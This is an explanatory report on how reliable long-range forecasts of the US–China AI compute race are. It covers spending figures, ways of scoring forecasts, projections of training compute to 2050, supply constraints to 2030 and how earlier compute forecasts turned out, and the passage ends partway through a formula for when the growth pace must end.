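# How reliable are multi-decade forecasts of AI competition and compute races?

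## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

A compute race is a competition in which rivals expand their computing power because others are expanding theirs. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rivals are companies and the states that back them, mainly the United States and China. Compute here means the computing power used to train AI systems or run them for users. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in equivalent chips, the number of chips of one reference type that would give the same power. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimated that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 (released in 2020) and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 (released in 2023). It also estimated that training compute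 grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024.

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five US companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on such assets in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing arm. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139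 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the year before, and that China's build-out is 15 to 20% the size of the US one. The best-known model developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the US, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI in China.

### Four meanings of "how long"

"How long will the race last?" can mean how long compute grows faster than price-performance, how long spending keeps rising, how long the rivals stay closely matched, or how long they see each other as rivals. A single date cannot cover all four, so each needs its own measurement.

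Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. If it improved by 40% a year (a figure invented for illustration), a company could run a training job 1.4 times as large each year on the same hardware budget. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for models among the ten largest at their release grew about 4.2 times a year after 2018. At that pace, if training runs stayed the same length, the hardware bill would triple every year and be about 59,000 times as large after ten years. Compute therefore cannot outgrow price-performance indefinitely, whatever the rivals intend. A reasonable sign that it has stopped doing so would be three consecutive years in which installed compute grew no faster than price-performance. A forecaster could apply the same test to the training compute of the largest models, but would have to specify which quantity the forecast covers, since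 the two can grow at different rates.

The rise in spending counts as over in the first full calendar year in which a fixed list of companies together spends less, after inflation, than the year before. Spending was still rising steeply in the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald also collected company statements that spending would rise again in 2027. However, Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* relays a Reuters calculation that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash from their operations. It was the first such shortfall since 2011. Further growth at this rate depends on reserves, lenders and shareholders. Some lenders have become wary. The yield on one bond of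 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing capacity, had risen to almost 18% by 25 November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Customers looked steadier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that none of the 180 technology executives surveyed at large US companies planned to cut their AI budget, but they answered between May and July, before the autumn fall in technology shares.

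Whether the rivals are close depends on the measure. Fortune (2026) reported in April, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, that the top US model led the top Chinese one by 2.7%. A gap in months is easier to follow over decades than a gap in points, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum. This gap is the number of months between a US model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. If it stayed above two years on several successive tests, few people would still call the rivals close. A count of chips would be a poor substitute. In *Why America Wins*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States has five times China's compute but leads by only three to six months, because the lead depends on how much compute a single project can concentrate. Closeness also depends on the field. Brookings,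 a US think tank, considers the United States ahead in software and AI agents, and China ahead in AI for machines that act in the physical world.

How governments regard each other is the hardest of these to measure, but their laws give some evidence of it. According to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits in November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Repealing such controls and not replacing them for several years would be fair evidence that the rivalry between the states had ended. Companies could still compete after that, so a forecast of this kind has to specify which rivals it covers.

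A race in spending can end while a race in compute continues. In an example with invented numbers, a company doubles its hardware spending twice and then holds it flat, while price-performance improves by 40% a year. The example covers six years, the useful life that Google gives for its servers, and assumes that no chip wears out in that time. One unit of compute is the amount that $1 billion bought in year 1.

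| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Compute bought | Installed compute | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 200 | 280 | 380 | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 400 | 784 | 1,164 | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 400 | 1,098 | 2,262 | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 400 | 1,537 | 3,798 | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 400 | 2,151 | 5,950 | 1.6 times |

Spending stops rising after year 3. Installed compute still grows faster than price-performance in year 6, because each year's purchases add to the existing chips, and its growth slows only gradually towards 1.4 times a year. Someone counting chips would therefore date the end of the race later than someone watching budgets, who would put it in year 3.

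### Whether the race has a finish line

So far this section has considered only a race that fades, but many of the people who make policy about the race expect someone to win it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" spread through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. The idea is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would gain lasting dominance. In a July 2025 speech reported in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), President Trump announced that America was "going to win" the AI race.

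Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, said in September 2026 that the AI race has no finish line and that the countries will be "constantly racing" (Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). His reasons are mostly economic. Search engines and social networks became near-monopolies because each new user made the service more useful to the others, but a person can use Anthropic's Claude while a friend uses ChatGPT, and can switch between them fairly easily. The United States and China also learn from and copy each other's discoveries. He suspects that fewer users will need the very best model over time, just as hardly anyone but a racing driver wants a car that goes 500 miles an hour. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second best "just may not work".

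The opposing case starts from that exception. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a lead of that size by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". Anthropic has an interest here, since the chip controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations, another US think tank, objected by asking what would happen to put the first country to reach AGI in a categorically different position if the other reached it perhaps six months later. Believers in a decisive lead usually answer that advanced AI would speed up AI research itself, widening the gap, or that the leader could use the interval to cripple its rival's efforts. The dispute is about whether either mechanism would work faster than the follower can copy.

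Part of this can be tested. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to evasion of export controls and to distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and it argues that policy can curb both. Furman treats copying as unavoidable. The November restrictions give some early evidence on who is right. According to Hindustan Times, Moonshot AI warned that without overseas computing capacity, the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. If the gap widens, Anthropic will have been right about copying, but that won't show whether a lead is decisive. Axios points to the nuclear and space races, where victories did not last long or mean much. Those are only two cases, though, and bombs and rockets can't help design their successors, as AI might. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in AI.

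If a decisive lead is possible, a single event could end both the close competition and the spending race within a year or two, and forecasters could not predict it by extrapolating from earlier years. In Furman's view, there is no such event to forecast, so forecasters need to estimate when each trend will change.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be checked only if it names an event, a date and a way to decide whether the event happened. In November 2026, PYMNTS reports, 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the large data-centre operators to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. To make that forecast checkable, the wording must specify in advance whether a postponement counts as a cut. A month earlier, according to Fitzgerald, Microsoft had lowered its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside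 suppliers were late. The 52% is also the share of managers who expected a cut, not the probability of one. If every manager had thought a cut 51% likely, all of them could have said they expected one.

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about: six months in the survey, 24 years for a forecast made in 2026 about 2050. For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

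Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is a stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p.

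Suppose an analyst in December 2026 states, for each of the next four years, the probability that the combined capital expenditure of four named companies will rise. We can compare these forecasts with a simple baseline that gives 80% for every year, because spending rose in four of every five past years. The probabilities, outcomes and baseline in this example are invented.

| Year | Analyst's probability of a rise | Outcome | Analyst's squared gap | Baseline's squared gap |
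|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.9 | rise (1) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2028 | 0.7 | rise (1) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2029 | 0.6 | fall (0) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2030 | 0.5 | rise (1) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.1775 | 0.19 |

The analyst looks skilled next to a constant answer of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. But the analyst barely beats the 80% rule, and only because of a single year. If spending had risen in 2029 as well, the analyst would have scored 0.1275 and the rule 0.04. Four results are too few to separate judgement from luck, and a forecaster working at long horizons may get no more than four in a career.

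Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave 70%, about 70% should occur. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still of little use. If spending rises in four years out of five, a rule that gives a rise an 80% chance every year is well calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the years when spending rises from the years when it doesn't. Making that distinction correctly improves a forecaster's Brier score.

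Many compute forecasts predict an amount, and these should include a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Nine in ten 90% intervals should contain the true value. Readers often confuse prediction intervals with ranges that show uncertainty about a past average. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. That interval is for the average growth rate. An interval for a future model has to be much wider, because individual models scatter widely around the average and the rate itself may change.

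The simplest baseline forecast of an amount assumes that its recent growth rate will continue. For training compute, growth of four times a year from GPT-3 gives about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A more elaborate model adds nothing unless its error is smaller than this factor of two. However, this test favors the baseline, because the data used to estimate the growth rate included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI obtained rates between roughly 3 and 7 times a year. Over the 2.8 years to GPT-4, these rates give between about 6.5 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the estimate for GPT-4, but its top is more than ten times its bottom after less than three years.

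### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. Long-range forecasts, including projections of compute to 2050, often assume that no transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two forecasters who agree about everything can still give different forecasts if only one forecast is conditional.

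Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben forecast whether AI spending will be lower in 2040 than in 2035. Ben gives this an unconditional probability of 50%. Ana gives it 80% if no transformative AI arrives before 2040 and 20% if it does, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her unconditional probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as Ben's. If she publishes only the 80%, readers can't work this out. Even if they also knew that she gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then, they could only place her unconditional probability between 40% and 90%, because they wouldn't know the 20% figure.

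The condition also complicates scoring. If transformative AI arrives in 2034, Ana's forecast is void and gets no score, while Ben's still counts in 2040, so their records would cover different sets of futures. The forecast also needs to specify in advance how to judge whether transformative AI has arrived. Otherwise, a forecaster whose number turned out wrong could claim that it had arrived and that the forecast was void.

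Assuming that transformative AI has not arrived by 2050 also changes what is being forecast. Rapid growth in compute might help bring about transformative AI, and the prospect of transformative AI is one reason investors pay for that growth. Slow progress and an early loss of investor patience are therefore more common in futures where it has not arrived by 2050 than in all possible futures. A compute forecast limited to those futures will tend to be lower than an unconditional one, by an amount that depends on how likely the forecaster thinks transformative AI is.

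## How compute growth is projected to 2050

Forecasters usually project training compute by splitting it into factors, extrapolating each one and multiplying the results. The most common split follows the money:

training compute = spending on hardware × price-performance × training time

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimated that a data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion, including buildings and networking, and would have a theoretical speed of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 2026. Chips never reach their theoretical speed in training, so he assumed 40% of it. A training run of 3.5 months, or 9.2 million seconds, would then use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

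Because the factors multiply, so do their yearly growth rates. Nesov found that between the training systems of 2024 and 2026, spending, meaning the purchase price of the hardware, grew by a factor of 2.35 a year and performance per dollar by 1.42. Together, these make training compute grow by a factor of 3.3 a year if runs stay the same length. Some statistics instead give the cost of a single run, which already rises with the length of the run, so multiplying by training time would count it twice. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the yearly growth of training costs at a factor of 3.5 and of chip performance per dollar at 1.49. Their product, 5.2, is already close to the measured growth in training compute, a factor of 5 a year.

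A commenter on Nesov's post preferred to follow the chips:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips in one run × training time

For the next three years, this commenter expected speed per unit of area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, chip production by 1.65, and the share going to one run by 1.5. With run length constant, compute would grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, the same rate as in the spending equation. Strictly, the equation needs the stock of installed chips rather than a year's output, but both rise at the same rate in steady growth. The two equations are true by definition, so they must agree if the inputs are right. Filling in both still helps, because someone who assumes flat spending can easily forget that chip factories might keep expanding.

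### Which factors can keep growing

Training time is the source of compute growth closest to its limit. A developer with a fixed release date can start a run early, or wait and use better chips for a shorter time. If the available technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, a run of T years achieves an amount of training proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which disputes this model, gives a limit of 42.6 months from hardware progress alone (g = 0.281). Epoch AI also included better algorithms, which it estimated gave a threefold gain a year, on top of a 1.35-fold gain in price-performance. This makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier runs had grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit of about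 nine months around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The trend toward longer training runs may already have ended. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, recent accounts suggested that frontier runs had settled at about two months. If so, developers could still increase training compute fourfold by training for longer, but only once. Without longer runs, compute would grow 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers added chips faster.

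The share of the world's AI chips used in one training run also has a maximum. *AI in 2030* estimates that a run uses about 2.5% of installed AI capacity while it is under way. In a 2024 study of constraints on scaling, Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company might hold a third of AI capacity and use 80% of that for training, or 26% of the total. The share could therefore grow about tenfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year and reaches 26% in about three and a half years, around 2029. Longer runs would postpone that date. Developers can get some of the extra chips from their own data centres, because Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

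Spending can grow for decades, but eventually only about as fast as the economy, unless AI speeds up economic growth. If spending per system grew 2.35-fold a year from $140 billion in 2028, it would reach $55 trillion in 2035, nearly as much as all the world's workers earn in a year.

The commenter estimated that AI chips take up only 5 to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, so AI chip production can grow for some years by displacing phone and laptop chips. After that, growth depends on new factories. TSMC's capacity grew 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, while its capital expenditure grew 15% a year. Epoch AI calculated that capacity could grow 27% a year if capital expenditure grew 50% a year, but no company can sustain that spending growth for long.

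The price-performance of chips has improved for decades, and any projection to 2050 depends mostly on it. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that AI hardware could improve at least 50-fold further. At 1.4 times a year, price-performance would reach a 50-fold gain in less than 12 years, by about 2037. For this growth to continue until 2050, the physical limit would have to be further away than that analysis guarantees, or manufacturing would have to keep getting cheaper.

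### Nesov's projection and its critics

Nesov started from the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The Abilene system would be about 160 times as fast four years later, an increase of 3.55 times a year. He projected that, with costs growing 2.35 times a year, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the first figure "borderline plausible" but thought companies probably could not pay the second unless AI had passed important capability thresholds by then.

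If spending stops rising after 2028, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.4 a year. The speed of the largest system would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase would take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years, until about 2050. Each tenfold increase would take 6.8 years, up from 1.8 years before the slowdown. The largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 10³² in 2050.

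This forecast assumes that AI does not achieve a transformative commercial success by about 2029 and that no transformative advance arrives in the following two decades. Nesov did not particularly expect this future, but he could not rule it out.

Small changes in the growth rate shift the date substantially. Every row of the table starts from 2028 and assumes constant run lengths. The last row is an illustration.

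| Growth per year | Assumption | Growth from 2028 to 2050 | Year the 2,000-fold growth is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 times | Chip output grows 1.3 times, chip efficiency 1.2 times | 18,000-fold | 2045 |
| 1.49 times | Flat spending, price-performance as Epoch AI measured it for 2023–2026 | 6,500-fold | 2047 |
| 1.40 times | Flat spending, Nesov's price-performance | 1,600-fold | 2050 |
| 1.30 times | Chip output grows 1.08 times, chip efficiency 1.2 times | 320-fold | 2057 |
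| 1.20 times | Flat spending, and chip progress slows as well | 55-fold | 2070 |

The first row comes from the commenter who based the projection on chip production. Once AI uses most of the advanced production lines, the share of chips in one run also stops growing, which leaves compute growing 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times a year. Nesov at first doubted that world chip production limits a single system, because its owner would run out of money first. The commenter suspected that Nesov had ignored falling profit margins at chip designers such as Nvidia. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. A quick fall in margins would also speed up growth before 2029, making the later slowdown look sharper.

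He later reached almost the same rate by projecting spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the big cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the largest AI companies of 2050 likewise spend three times as much a year as those of 2027–2029, and put two years of spending into one system, that system will cost $840 billion. This is six times the $140 billion cost of the 2028 system, and the increase adds as much compute as about five years of improvement in compute per dollar at 1.4 times a year, so the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete in about 2045. Averaged over the period, spending grows 1.1 times a year and compute about 1.55 times. However, he expected a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

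Both routes to 2045 have weaknesses. The $80 billion figure is already out of date, since Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, roughly ten times as much as the dot-com projects. That would favour an even earlier date, but 2026 may be the peak of a boom, which would make it a poor guide to what companies can sustain. The assumed growth in chip output of 1.3 times a year is far above TSMC's historical rate of 1.08, and the commenter admitted that 1.3 might be too optimistic after 2035. At TSMC's rate, the date moves to 2057.

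Another commenter challenged the assumption, shared by all these calculations, that chips will keep getting more efficient. Chips have improved because the industry spent ever more on research, and AI chips are becoming the main source of that money. If spending on them stops growing, research budgets will stop growing too, and efficiency gains could drop to almost nothing. Nesov answered that the industry takes many years to turn money into better chips, so the spending of the 2020s may still improve chips in the 2030s. He added that people had always found it hard to predict what would keep chip progress going, even while it continued, and that he used the trend as an anchor without much confidence in it. He conceded that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled. The commenter's objection seems to me the most serious one to the projection, because the data behind the 1.4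 figure include no long period in which spending was flat and chips kept improving steadily. A forecaster who assumes flat spending should probably also assume slower chip progress.

### Testing each constraint to 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how much of each input the world could supply by 2030, rather than extrapolating compute and asking who would pay for it. It then calculated the largest training run each supply would allow, but left open whether investors would want to pay for such a run.

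The study's power estimate starts with American data centres, which had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW). At 15% growth a year, they would have 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. One company could put 26% of that, or 8 GW, into a single training run spread over several sites. A run on trend for 2030 would need about 6 GW. This figure is scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but hardware would be four times as efficient, lower numerical precision would double that efficiency, and training would last three times as long, so the run would need about 200 times the power.

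The study did the same for chips, data and latency. Data is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Latency is the unavoidable delay while chips pass results to each other, and it limits how many training steps fit into a few months.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
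| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million equivalents of Nvidia's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a probability distribution and linked those that would probably move together, such as chip production and power supply. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chips the next. The largest runs of 2024 would reach the same size by 2030 if compute grew 4 times a year.

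The conclusion is sensitive to run length. If frontier runs stay at about two months, the threefold saving from longer training disappears and the same run needs about 17 GW, which is about twice the central estimate of 8 GW but still within the range. *AI in 2030* extrapolated the power trend directly and reached about 10 GW.

Nesov is also less optimistic than Epoch AI about data. Epoch AI assumed that developers would use 20 tokens for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Nesov drew on newer measurements to suggest that very sparse models might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter. Training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, so at that ratio a given stock of data supports a run with only a twelfth of the compute. Epoch AI's range for data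 would fall to between 5 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and its lower end would be close to what the Abilene system could do in 2026. Neither range includes synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, and developers can also train several times on the same text. A shortage of human text would therefore probably make extra compute less useful before making it unusable.

The two approaches give similar cost estimates. At Nesov's prices, a system that could complete 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 3.5 months would cost about $260 billion in 2030. *AI in 2030* puts the hardware for a run of about that size at about $200 billion. That $200 billion is well above Nesov's $140 billion for 2028 but far below $770 billion, because Epoch AI's target for 2030 is below his trend line.

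None of these constraint studies goes past 2030, so they cover only the first few years of a projection to 2050, though their numbers give some indication of later limits. Nesov's run of 10³² FLOP would be at the top of the latency range, so by 2050 engineers would need different networks or training methods. Power looks like less of an obstacle if energy efficiency keeps improving by 1.28 times a year after 2030, as it did between 2010 and 2024. The run would then need about 22 GW at the length that Epoch AI assumed. But that rate means a 140-fold gain in 20 years, well beyond the 50-fold gain that the theoretical analysis supports.

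### Longer waits for larger projects

Even a sufficient supply of compute might arrive late. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy a larger number in about half a year. A data centre costing several billion dollars takes one to two years to build. An investment of $300 billion could require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

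These lead times matter because investors do not know what the next scale-up will earn. They prefer to invest in steps and see the returns from each before funding the next, and longer projects delay those returns. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was expanding it by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that lead times would push this to about 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase would explain less than two years of the delay, and the rest comes from letting the longer waits accumulate as projects grow.

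They are uncertain about the size of the effect. Their main estimate is that a tenfold increase adds a year, but they allowed that it might add four months "instead of 8 months". xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also learn to judge a model's commercial value from tests before its release, instead of waiting for the returns.

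### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, has no new value for the 2030 ceiling, the nine-month limit or the trillion-dollar cluster, but several of the inputs have changed. All figures in this table are Epoch AI's.

| Quantity | Estimates from 2024 and 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4 to 5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Growth in training cost | 2.5 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
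| Growth in price-performance | 1.3 to 1.4 times a year | 1.49 times a year since 2023 |
| Growth in AI chip capacity | 2.3 times a year (installed) | 2.5 times a year (sold each quarter) |
| Meta's Hyperion data centre | Late 2029 or 2030 | 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028 |

If costs grow faster, spending reaches its limit sooner. If price-performance improves faster, compute grows faster once spending has levelled off. With price-performance improving 1.49 times a year, Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase takes 19 years instead of 22.6, and the optimal training run would shorten from 8.6 months to 8.0. But I wouldn't extend the new rate to 2050, because it covers only three years and only chips, and much of it comes from one product generation. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

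There is little sign so far of the predicted effect of lead times. Epoch AI now finds that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, near the short end of what Edelman and Ho assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had doubled every nine months since 2024. This is much slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, but the later figures show no further slowdown. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Growth in OpenAI's capacity may be starting to slow, however. Epoch AI notes that this capacity tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, but would grow about 2.5 times a year to 2027 if OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts turned out to mean 12 GW.

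Training runs are harder to check. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is an eighth of what Nesov expected the Abilene system to be capable of in 2026.

### From slower compute to later capabilities

Companies and governments care about compute mainly because of what AI can do with it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay new capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

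Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E, while new ideas may become harder to find as A grows:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

When E grows steadily, A settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, everything on the right-hand side then moves in proportion to total compute. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates in the past, so the ratio between the rates must have been constant, which gives the forecasting formula:

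future growth of horizon = (past growth of horizon / past growth of compute) × future growth of compute

The growth rates here are logarithmic. If compute growth falls by half, horizon growth also falls by half, and the doubling time doubles. As an illustration, suppose compute growth drops from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, as in Nesov's projection. That is 27% of the earlier rate in logarithmic terms, so the horizon would double every 26 months instead of every seven. A tenfold longer horizon would take more than seven years instead of two. (Nesov's figures are for the largest training system, not for all research compute, so this combination is only approximate.)

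Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's internal projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

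The evidence for a constant ratio is thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family used different amounts of compute but nearly the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training. However, the gains levelled off slightly in the largest models. Including that slowdown in the forecast increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

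They also assumed that compute, not researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changed little, since halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that did the research themselves could change the result far more, but the model rules out such progress without more compute. A simple way to test the constant ratio is to watch whether the time horizon starts growing faster while compute growth stays the same. If it does, the ratio is wrong, and so are the delays calculated from it.

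The model also assumes that capabilities respond to compute immediately. A commenter on Nesov's post expected a lag, because developers need time to learn to use larger systems and can get more out of existing chips when new ones stop arriving. The commenter thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

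## How earlier forecasts of AI compute turned out

Forecasts of AI compute made since 2018 are old enough to check. In May 2018, OpenAI published an analysis of the largest training runs since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The largest was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, which used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 to 3.5 months, or grown about 11-fold a year.

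Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford this growth in compute. In a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy used a compute forecast to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) returned to Carey's question and also considered the supply of chips. The same year, Epoch AI projected how long fast growth would last before it slowed to the rate of Moore's law, the observation that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years. The compute figures in the last column of the table are Epoch AI's estimates.

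| Forecast | Assumption | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-2018 | Existing kinds of hardware are enough | Growth of 11 times a year until 2023 | Growth slowed to about 4 times a year around 2018 |
| Carey, July 2018 | No run costs more than $20 billion (company) or $200 billion (government) | The pace ends between early 2022 and mid-2028 at the latest | It ended sooner |
| Cotra, 2020: spending | Excitement about deep learning continues | The largest run costs $1 billion by 2025 | Probably somewhat less |
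| Cotra, 2020: algorithms | Progress on general tasks is slower than on image recognition | Efficiency improves about 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| Cotra, 2020: headline | Biology indicates how much compute is needed | Median date for transformative AI is 2050 | Still open, but now looks late |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Compute prices stay flat or halve every two to four years | The pace breaks by early 2025 at the latest | It had already broken |
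| Epoch AI, 2022 | Growth of 4 times a year lasts 8 to 18 more years | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, Moore's law again from about 2030 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, return not yet due |

### Calculating when the pace must end

Carey's argument needs only three numbers. If the largest run costs S₀ today, its cost grows by a factor g each year, and nobody will pay more than S_max, the trend can last for T years:

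T = ln(S_max / S₀) / ln g

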